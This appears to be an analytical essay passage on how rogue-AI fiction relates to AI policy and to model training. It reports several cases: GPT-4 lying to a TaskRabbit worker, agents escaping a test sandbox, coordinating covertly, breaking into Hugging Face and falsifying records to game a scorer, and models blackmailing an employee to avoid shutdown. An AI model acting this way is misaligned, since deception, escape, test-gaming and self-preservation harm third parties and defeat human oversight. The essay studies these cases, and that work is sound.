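Other outlets soon made the film sound more important. Two days after the signing, Fortune (2023) wrote that it "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. WFMK, a Michigan radio station, called the order "partially inspired" by the film. The A.V. Club made the strongest claim in its headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*, which the June meeting contradicts. All three relied on Reed's remark to the Associated Press, so they aren't independent evidence. Reed's wording also implies that Biden was already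 worried.

Reed watched the film with Biden and may well be right that it made him more worried. But Reed was also promoting a new policy, and a story about a Tom Cruise film is easier to remember than one about a Cabinet discussion. Nothing in the report shows that the order would have been different, or later, without the film.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. This shows that at least one set of AI rules was easy to lift, but it is only weak evidence against the legal argument, because a president can cancel an executive order much more easily than a law or a licensing agency.

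### Vance and "building Frankenstein"

In September 2026, at a technology conference in Los Angeles run by the All-In podcast, Vice President JD Vance told AI companies not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask the government for regulation. His full remarks show that he was not dismissing AI risk as a horror story, as the headlines could suggest.

Vance's remarks followed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for AI companies to slow down and for governments to coordinate controls. The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* quotes Vance criticising people at the frontier of AI for "throwing up their hands" and proposing a "one-world governance structure" as the answer to their own monster. He said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop or, if it was too late for that, build defences against it. He also complained that Anthropic's newest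 models included a hacking tool, and that other companies were desperate for the means to defend themselves but couldn't get access to them. He accepted that Amodei's fears were sincere.

Vance was therefore using the story to put responsibility on the makers. This suits Mary Shelley's novel, in which Frankenstein is the scientist, who abandons his creature as soon as it comes to life. Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te* ("If you're building Frankenstein, stop"), which relays a report from The Guardian, presents Vance as less dismissive of the danger than Trump, who wrote that week that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. In an NBC interview reported by the Russian news site 72news in October, Vance repeated the image and said that the risks were real. He worried that current attempts at regulation would free developers from responsibility.

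Shortly before the Frankenstein remarks were published, IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reported that Vance wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address AI's risks and keep the United States ahead of China.

Vance had argued against heavy regulation of AI since at least February 2025, so Frankenstein doesn't explain his wariness of it. At a summit in Paris that month, he compared AI with the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill it, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*. By September 2026 he had switched to the frightening comparison with Frankenstein, but he still resisted much of the regulation others wanted. His tone may have changed for political reasons. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*,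 called it a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. The change may also have been sincere, since Vance had recently spoken of a "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, as reported in Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026).

The comparison makes his advice sound easier to follow than it is. Shelley's scientist has no competitors, so he could prevent the disaster by stopping. If one AI company stops, its rivals can carry on, which is why Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down together.

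### Whether these cases support the legal argument

These cases give little support to the legal argument that frightening stories push officials towards restrictions. Biden's order is the most obvious place to look for that effect, but the Associated Press account of it mentions no pause, moratorium or licensing agency, the three policies warned about in that argument. Science fiction's reputation made the disarmament groups reluctant to ask for a ban, and Vance used a famous monster to argue against new rules.

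The argument also assumes that hostile machines in fiction create the fear, but Carpenter (2013) suspected that the fear came first. She pointed out that armed robots are not always villains in American films and television, so the stories alone can't explain why people discussing policy keep choosing the ones about uprisings. She thought they chose them because they were already uneasy about machines that decide whom to kill. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru attributes more influence to popular culture, saying in CISAC's *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* that it has "huge power to shape peoples' thinking". Both could be right if uneasy people choose frightening stories and the stories then make them more uneasy.

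Four cases can't settle the matter, partly because we know only about cases in which somebody mentioned a story. A senator might vote for a moratorium because a lifetime of films has left them vaguely uneasy about AI, yet never mention *The Terminator* or realize that it had any effect. The legal argument is mainly about this kind of influence, which speeches and press reports are unlikely to reveal.

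As with good-story bias, nobody knows how far to correct for such an influence, and an official who tries too hard to avoid sounding like a film might ignore a real danger. Officials would do better to check whether the case for a policy holds up without the story, as Vessey did when he looked into Reagan's question.

The same check applies to arguments against a policy. If licensing would stifle innovation, that is a reason to oppose it whether or not anyone has seen *The Terminator*. The preference for existing arrangements could make people slow to introduce necessary rules as well as to remove unnecessary ones.

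## The argument that fiction draws attention away from design and human decisions

Some critics of rogue-AI films worry less about too much regulation than about people looking for danger in the wrong place. Their complaint, the misdirection argument, concerns what people neglect as well as what they fear. It has four premises:

1. Stories about rogue AI put the danger in the machine's own will.
2. Audiences, including experts, carry that picture over to real systems.
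3. The attention they give it comes at the expense of design, data, deployment and accountability.
4. Real harm comes mainly from those neglected things.

If any of these is false, the argument fails as it stands, though a narrower version may survive.

### Who makes the argument

Few people have stated all four premises, and some who make the argument aren't mainly talking about fiction. In 2016, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. This worry doesn't depend on films, because the fears could come from anywhere. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite the *Nature* article as an early example of the worry.

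The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who expect a robot takeover confuse intelligence with a desire for power. He accepted that anyone can imagine a malevolent computer that controls everything and can't be stopped, but his advice was "don't build one", as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their 2019 essay "Don't Fear the Terminator", the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution, which machines haven't been through. They were more concerned about what people might do with AI.

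Emilia Javorsky uses part of the same argument for a different purpose. She thinks the Terminator gets in the way of the Future of Life Institute's own warnings. She told Scientific American that "you can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine", and she wants people to imagine other dangers and better futures rather than stop worrying.

In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the journalist Amanda Gefter argues that today's AI systems show no evidence of having their own goals or a will to survive. She thinks stories that suggest otherwise are closer to marketing copy, and that companies tell them because they assume the stories make their technology look powerful.

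### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Gefter opens with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television in 2024. In his version, OpenAI tested whether its model GPT-4 could solve CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles websites use to block bots. GPT-4 couldn't, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve one. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The audience gasped when Harari told the story on *The Daily Show*. He concluded from it that AI could already manipulate people.

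Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading". ARC Evals, which organized the test and later became the research organization METR, published much of the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*, and the published portion largely supports her.

| Part of the story | Harari's version | The transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a person | GPT-4 thought of it | The prompt told GPT-4 to hire a human, and supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card |
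| Using the website | GPT-4 did it alone | GPT-4 gave commands, and a researcher typed, clicked and described the pages |
| Asking the worker to solve a puzzle | GPT-4 thought of it | GPT-4 planned to give the puzzle to another copy of itself, and a researcher replaced that plan with a hint about the worker |
| The excuse about poor eyesight | GPT-4 made it up | GPT-4 made it up |
| The outcome | The worker solved the puzzle | The worker solved two, but the second answer came too late and GPT-4 never logged in |

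The researchers wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of the models they had, so they helped when GPT-4 got stuck on something that seemed trivial. But somebody who hears only Harari's version will think GPT-4 came up with a plan to recruit a human, when people had given it the plan, the money and a hint.

The lie is harder to explain away. Just before telling it, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The false name may have encouraged it to pose as a person, and ARC Evals redacted part of the prompt, so we can't rule out an instruction to keep its identity secret. The published text contains no instruction to lie, though. Harari was wrong about most of the details, but he may have been right about the one that mattered most to him, that nobody told GPT-4 to lie.

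The story had already been shortened before Harari told it. The episode first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and the description that Vice quoted from it ended with the human providing the results, without mentioning that the login failed. Gefter had gone to the transcripts to show the human role in the episode, but the essay still needed a correction four days after publication because it had misdescribed how people guided the model.

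The example shows how easily a retelling can leave out human decisions, but it doesn't show that fiction was the cause. The story is better without the prompt and the debit card, which gave Harari a simpler reason to omit them.

### Reckless makers and wilful machines

The premise that stories put the danger in the machine's will is false of fiction in general. The managers in *R.U.R.* argue about which of them is to blame, the government in *Colossus* hands its missiles over to the computer, and Stark leaves Ultron unattended when it first starts up. If the *SciFi-Benchmark* figures are right, fictional machines also misread their instructions more often than they act to protect themselves. Eden complains that the popular idea of a singularity comes from malevolent machines and largely ignores subtler ones, such as those in *2001* and *Ex Machina*. The premise may still be true of the few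 images that newspapers keep reusing.

The argument would be stronger if it focused on which human decisions the stories show. In films, the blame often falls on a proud inventor or a power-hungry general, and rarely on an engineer who decides that an alert can wait until morning. Someone who learned about AI from *Age of Ultron* might look for a reckless genius and overlook shared passwords, badly written tests and unclear lines of responsibility.

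The evidence that audiences apply fiction's picture of AI to real systems is patchy. Experiments with viewers suggest that a film can leave people with a clear picture of a machine without making them more afraid of it, and none of the experiments tested experts. Some of the scholars interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that familiar stories distract the public from what AI can currently do. One said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. If this is right, researchers' own thought experiments can misdirect attention just as Hollywood films can.

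Not everyone who grew up with these stories fears the machine's will. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes a childhood full of science fiction and says he worries much more about people using AI to hurt other people. But one reason he gives for worrying less about AI itself is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. This reasoning also makes the outcome depend on the machine's character, so a hopeful picture of AI can draw attention away from design just as a frightening one can.

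### Whether one fear crowds out another

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested the premise about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

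The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group. The experiments didn't all ask the same questions.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
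| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. If this had distracted them from immediate harms, the other rows should show falls, but only one figure does. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. There was no such fall in the larger June experiment, and its figures make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

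Participants were also more concerned about immediate harms to begin with. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the message was about nearby harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. If warnings of extinction hold the public's attention relatively poorly, they are unlikely to draw much of it away from other issues.

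These studies used messages and headlines rather than fiction, and they tested the public rather than experts. Rating scales also let people express concern about both biased software and extinction without choosing between them, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have a limited number of inspectors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, similarly accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas leave well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

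Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed what they call the Distraction Argument from articles by critics of existential-risk warnings. The argument is that these warnings increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for systems that don't yet exist. For each effect, they asked whether it was real, whether the warnings had caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

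They found little support for most of this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success explained this more simply than talk of extinction did. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries gained influence over policy while playing down risks, so AI executives probably don't need frightening warnings to gain it. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers.

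Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute. Readers can check its reasoning, however, and it acknowledges some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about current harms might prioritize removing biased material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would do little good.

Swoboda and colleagues note that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while talk of extinction increased. That rules out a collapse in interest, but interest might have grown faster without the competition. If spending on a problem rises from $10 million to $12 million when it would otherwise have reached $15 million, the problem has lost $3 million even though its budget grew. Nobody has a good way to estimate how much interest AI ethics would otherwise have attracted, and it would be even harder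 to isolate the effect of films.

### What people and machines did in the attack on Hugging Face

In 2023, *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The contrast between present and future risks seemed less clear after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, which are models that can act on a computer as well as write answers, broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was a present harm that involved machines doing things nobody had asked them to do.

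OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Its technical report, published in August, gives dates for the company's decisions and the agents' actions. The "software store" in the table is an internal service the agents could install programs from.

| 2026 | What people at OpenAI did | What agents did without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| May | Set some impossible tasks by mistake, and gave many agents the same login for the software store | Tried to break through the store to the internet, eventually succeeded, and left notes there for each other |
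| 26 June to 4 July | Investigated an alert and let the test continue | Took control of the store, which stopped working |
| 5 to 7 July | Shut down the store, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed testing | |
| 8 to 13 July | Ran tests with some safeguards switched off | Set up a new message board, reached the internet, and used other people's login details to break into Hugging Face |
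| 19 to 20 July | Noticed suspicious activity, linked it to the break-in and told Hugging Face | |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how far the agents went beyond their instructions. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

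None of this required the agents to hate people. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. At that stage, the agents seemed to have been looking for the test's answers. METR later concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, as part of a larger effort to fool it.

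People's decisions mattered at every stage. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which the makers of the test had included by accident. After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the store failed a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realize how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

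The decision to test hacking with safeguards off explains only part of what happened. OpenAI did this deliberately, to measure what the models could do at full strength, and says that the protections on its public products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. But on 8 May, during training, an agent with a spreadsheet to complete couldn't open some of the files it needed and tried to break through the software store to reach them, although nobody had given it a hacking task.

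The premise that harm comes *mainly* from human decisions makes sense only if we can divide up the causes, and here we can't. The attack would probably not have happened if OpenAI had stopped testing after the June alert, and it would not have happened if the agents had reported that their tasks were impossible and stopped. The continued testing and the agents' behavior were both necessary, so there is no sensible way to call the attack 70% human and 30% machine. Responsibility is a separate matter, and OpenAI has to answer for the attack whatever its agents did, because an agent can't pay compensation or appear before a committee.

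The way the investigation worked gives the misdirection argument some support. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The independent evidence is therefore mostly about the agents' behaviour, and the public depends on OpenAI for much of the account of what its staff decided. The agents' secret message board also makes a much better story than an on-call engineer's advice. But the limits on what outsiders could examine came from OpenAI's terms rather than from fiction.

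### Whether fixing human mistakes would be enough

Some critics go further and say that if human failings are behind every AI disaster, we can prevent disasters by correcting those failings and don't need to do much research on AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. They reply that the argument is empty if every possible failure counts as a human one, because any technology would then be safe if people were wise enough. They add that we may have to study the frightening scenarios to learn which human failings matter.

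The summer's events fit that reply quite well. OpenAI's responders saw the agents using the software store as a message board in June, but the company didn't have a good enough idea of what hundreds of cooperating agents might do next. More attention to the machines' behaviour would have helped people make a better decision, so in this case it didn't compete with attention to human decisions.

Another version, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Pinker's "don't build one" is its shortest form. Taken literally, this is close to what many campaigners want, and Swoboda and colleagues say that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause can be read as applying the same principle. They are less confident about chances that come after a superintelligence exists, because it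 could manipulate the people who are supposed to stop it.

In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked about an AI trying to cause human extinction, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse. The agents in July were far from superintelligent, but the break-in ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity. By then Hugging Face had noticed and disclosed the incident, but the people who could switch the agents off had not noticed it.

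### Misalignment as a design error

Researchers who study misalignment can fairly reply that they already work on design, because a system with the wrong goal is a developer's mistake. On this view, calling the attack on Hugging Face a case of misalignment directs attention towards the developer, because it leads people to ask what in the training produced the behaviour.

The developer and its investigators treated it more or less that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company's technical report discusses how training can reward a model for cheating, and how the persistence that makes an agent useful can make misalignment worse. METR has since called for independent investigations, which according to The Decoder would examine whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular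 training runs and whether their planned fixes would deal with the cause.

Gefter would probably accept all this and still object to any talk of machines that want to survive. She relies mainly on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks real autonomy requires something like a living body that has to keep working to hold itself together. Such a system would care about existing before it cared about anybody's task. If a job might make it overheat, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. A language model's words don't affect whether it continues to exist, so on this account it has nothing at stake. Gefter concludes that self-preservation can't be a mere subgoal, contrary to what Geoffrey Hinton and others have argued.

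Instrumental convergence doesn't require a system to care about its own existence, so it can apply even if Di Paolo is right about what such caring takes. A chess program protects its king without caring about it. An agent can lie, leave its test environment or, as in one well-known experiment, blackmail someone without having what Di Paolo would call a will. In Gefter's essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that systems with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". That warning has held up better than the conclusion of the essay, which came out three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

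The reply from misalignment researchers is limited, though, because misalignment is only one kind of design error. A face-recognition system that does exactly what a police force wants isn't misaligned in this sense, and neither is a program that replaces workers as planned. Crawford and Calo were writing about systems already in use, and many of the harms people worry about there arise when the systems do what their owners intended. A company could do excellent work on misalignment and still neglect those harms.

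### Commissioning different stories

If the wrong stories misdirect people, better ones might help, and several organizations have tried to produce them. The Future of Life Institute has run a Worldbuilding Competition in which mixed teams invent futures with friendly AI. In one, a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another, AI programs argue for peace. The institute also worked with Hollywood, Health & Society and others to set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, first held in 2022. One winning television script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally until a murder shakes their confidence. In another, AI has moved heavy industry off the planet and the land is recovering.

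Some academics are also looking for other ways to imagine AI. Nina Beguš at Berkeley wants a new discipline, the "artificial humanities", that would use fiction and philosophy to think about what AI could be. Stanford HAI's *Stories for the Future* describes a workshop where participants looked to actual research for story material unlike Hollywood's, such as models that decode whale sounds and agents that simulate small societies.

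These projects may make people more hopeful, but the misdirection argument is that fiction draws attention away from design and human decisions, and hopeful stories can do that too. A story about a kind AI that distributes goods fairly can leave out who wrote its rules, who checks them and who can overrule it, just as *The Terminator* mostly does. *Slaughterbots*, the short film Stuart Russell made with the institute, is frightening but shows human responsibility more clearly, because its drones kill the people they were sent to kill and the danger comes from whoever sends them.

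One experiment suggests that stories about ordinary uses of AI can widen people's attention. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) asked people what harms an AI system in healthcare might cause, and sorted the answers into 17 types. In the group that had no story, damage to health, loss of a service and invasion of privacy made up 79% of the answers. People who read a story gave a wider range of answers, and people who also discussed it gave the widest. Only the last group mentioned political and civic harms, cultural harms or violence that technology makes easier.

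The researchers measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are distributed more evenly over more types of harm. It was 2.33 without a story, 2.93 with one and 3.70 with a story and discussion, equivalent to answers spread evenly over about five, eight and 13 types. The larger increase came with the discussion, so the story doesn't explain the whole rise, and a longer list of harms isn't necessarily a better guide to which ones are likely. Still, the people who had read fiction thought of more ways in which a system's design and use could hurt someone, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the misdirection argument were right.

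## Language models trained on stories of rogue AI

Fiction could add to AI risk without changing any expert's mind, because language models learn from it too. A model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of web pages, books and articles, including novels, film plots and forum arguments about Skynet. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text but isn't yet a dependable assistant. In post-training, developers then use sample conversations and rewards for good answers to make it behave like one.

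In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that pretraining gives a model a wide range of humanlike "personas", and that post-training probably selects among them more than it creates a new one. If he is right, a model that can write convincing lines for HAL has something like HAL among its personas, and the developer has to make sure that nothing causes the model to adopt it.

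### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Some researchers suspect that text describing misbehaving AI makes the models trained on it misbehave more. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, set out this hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, in the March 2025 post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). The hypothesis gives experts a reason to care about fiction even if they are sure no film has affected their own judgement.

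Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text that included statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. The model had learned a description of a chatbot and then behaved as described. A model trained on descriptions of an AI that lies to avoid being switched off might likewise lie.

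Turner has noticed that much of the misbehaviour researchers find in AI systems closely resembles what people had already predicted online. The predictions may have been correct, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour. Turner told Transformer that this last hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. Other researchers more or less dismiss it.

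In one of the clearest examples from a commercial model, Anthropic found during the training of Claude 4 that the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own experiments. The likely reason is that the training data included transcripts of those experiments, which Anthropic had published. Safety papers may therefore contribute more to this problem than fiction such as *The Terminator*.

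### Changing what a model learns about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues report what they call the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out text about AI or sinister non-human minds such as HAL, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more models each got the ordinary text plus a large set of invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set the AI does the wrong thing, and in the other it considers doing wrong but behaves well. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction passages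 and film plot summaries.

The team then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. One question was inspired by a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In it, the model is designing its own successor and must say whether it would give the successor its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. For 2,671 "matched" questions, the invented documents covered the same situations, with nearly 2,800 of each kind per question. The team wrote no documents about the other 1,503 "held-out" questions.

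The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after the same post-training. It includes a fifth model, for which the team added the documents about bad behaviour only at the end of pretraining.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Matched, before | Held out, before | Matched, after | Held out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
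| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Adding examples of good behaviour helped by far the most, and the benefit carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. Filtering helped too. The comparison between the first two rows is the most relevant to the worry about fiction, because it uses text that people wrote. But the filter removed safety research, news and forum posts along with the novels, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from stories.

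Some of that difference may also reflect guesswork. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% is close to having no preference. Tice and colleagues checked whether the models favoured an option because of its position in the list, and found a modest bias that was strongest in the model trained on ordinary text. They averaged the results over both orders, which moves a biased model's score towards 50%.

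The results for bad examples are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Spreading these examples throughout pretraining raised the misaligned share by six percentage points on matched questions but did not raise it on held-out ones. After post-training, this model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. For example, a model trained without examples of deception might be harder to train not to deceive people.

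Yet the same kind of documents did clear harm when they came at the end of pretraining, raising the misaligned share to 68% even on held-out questions. Post-training removed only part of the effect. Depending on the wording of the prompt, this model still chose the misaligned action on held-out questions four to ten percentage points more often than the model trained on ordinary text. Science fiction is presumably scattered through pretraining rather than concentrated at the end, so the weaker result is probably the better guide to its effect.

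All these results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and picking a bad answer is much easier than carrying out a deception. The team had the resources to train only one model for each mix, so it couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance between training runs. Its post-training was also much simpler than large AI companies'.

Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, but only stories about good AI. One collection rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a friendly machine, giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion. Another contained nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both worked much less well than the documents written around the test situations. The team thought that many of the words in stories describe scenery and other characters, and that small models may be unable to apply a lesson from a novel to a decision about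 deceiving a developer. Stories about bad AI may not teach small models much either, though nobody has tested this.

### The same documents in a larger model

Companies put their models through far more post-training than Tice and colleagues could. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether the effect would survive that much post-training. The company took a model about the size of its o4-mini that had finished ordinary pretraining. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved ones, an extra stage that researchers call midtraining. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

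On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. In conversation, the copy trained on bad behaviour usually did about as well as the copy trained on good behaviour, and neither did worse than the copy with no extra documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the copy trained on good behaviour. When the copies acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

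OpenAI's tentative explanation is that any documents about misalignment make the subject more prominent in what a model has learned, which helps later training produce good behaviour. That would be almost the reverse of self-fulfilling misalignment. However, the copy trained on good behaviour did better on a test of blackmail, so the content of the documents may matter for some kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI called the results preliminary and noted that 340 million tokens (words or parts of words) might have been too few.

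### Blackmail, and an AI by another name

The best-known claim about science fiction and language models also concerns blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. In one version, the model learned that an employee named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude and other models often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

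Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues set out Anthropic's explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the blackmail test required the model to use tools and act alone. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story would.

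They supported this with a related test that gave the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. This fits the idea that the model was playing a part, but post-training had taught good behaviour to a character named Claude, so we would expect worse behaviour under another name whatever the cause of the misbehaviour.

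The team then used a language model to generate stories in which an AI acts in accordance with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were plainly fictional and didn't involve blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them, before a little ordinary chat training, significantly reduced misbehaviour on the tests. Training on a much larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

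The fall to 19% doesn't show what the stories contributed, because the constitutional documents changed at the same time. In a separate, more useful comparison, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to a set of other documents, and misbehaviour fell further, by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. These stories showed an AI with good "mental health" that could set boundaries, manage self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. The narration explained what the character was thinking as well as what it did.

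Stories about good AI seem to have helped Anthropic's models more than the small models in the earlier study. The difference might come from the size of the models or from the explanations in the narration. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what makes such stories work, and acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

Anthropic also found that the benefits of the constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding, but a difference in rewards may explain why. Anthropic rewarded its model for avoiding harm, which presumably strengthened what the documents had taught, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Whether a good character learned from documents lasts may depend on whether later training supports it.

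Anthropic was testing its own product with its own methods. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they used only mid-sized and small models and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. They also don't claim that stories would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. OpenAI included rewards for cheating in its account of the attack on Hugging Face, so better stories alone would probably not have prevented it.

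### Whether science fiction was to blame

Many people heard a simpler version of these findings. Ars Technica titled its article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), but in the public statement it quotes, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That includes safety research, news reports and forum posts as well as novels. Kutasov and colleagues did name science fiction, but they said only that the model had "most likely" learned from it what to expect of an AI. They didn't test this by training a model without science fiction.

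Training on stories about well-behaved AI improved the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that stories about rogue AI caused the misbehaviour. In the same research, Anthropic got one of its best results without fiction. It trained Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Misbehaviour across three tests, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. That drop doesn't show that bad advice in the training data caused the misbehaviour either.

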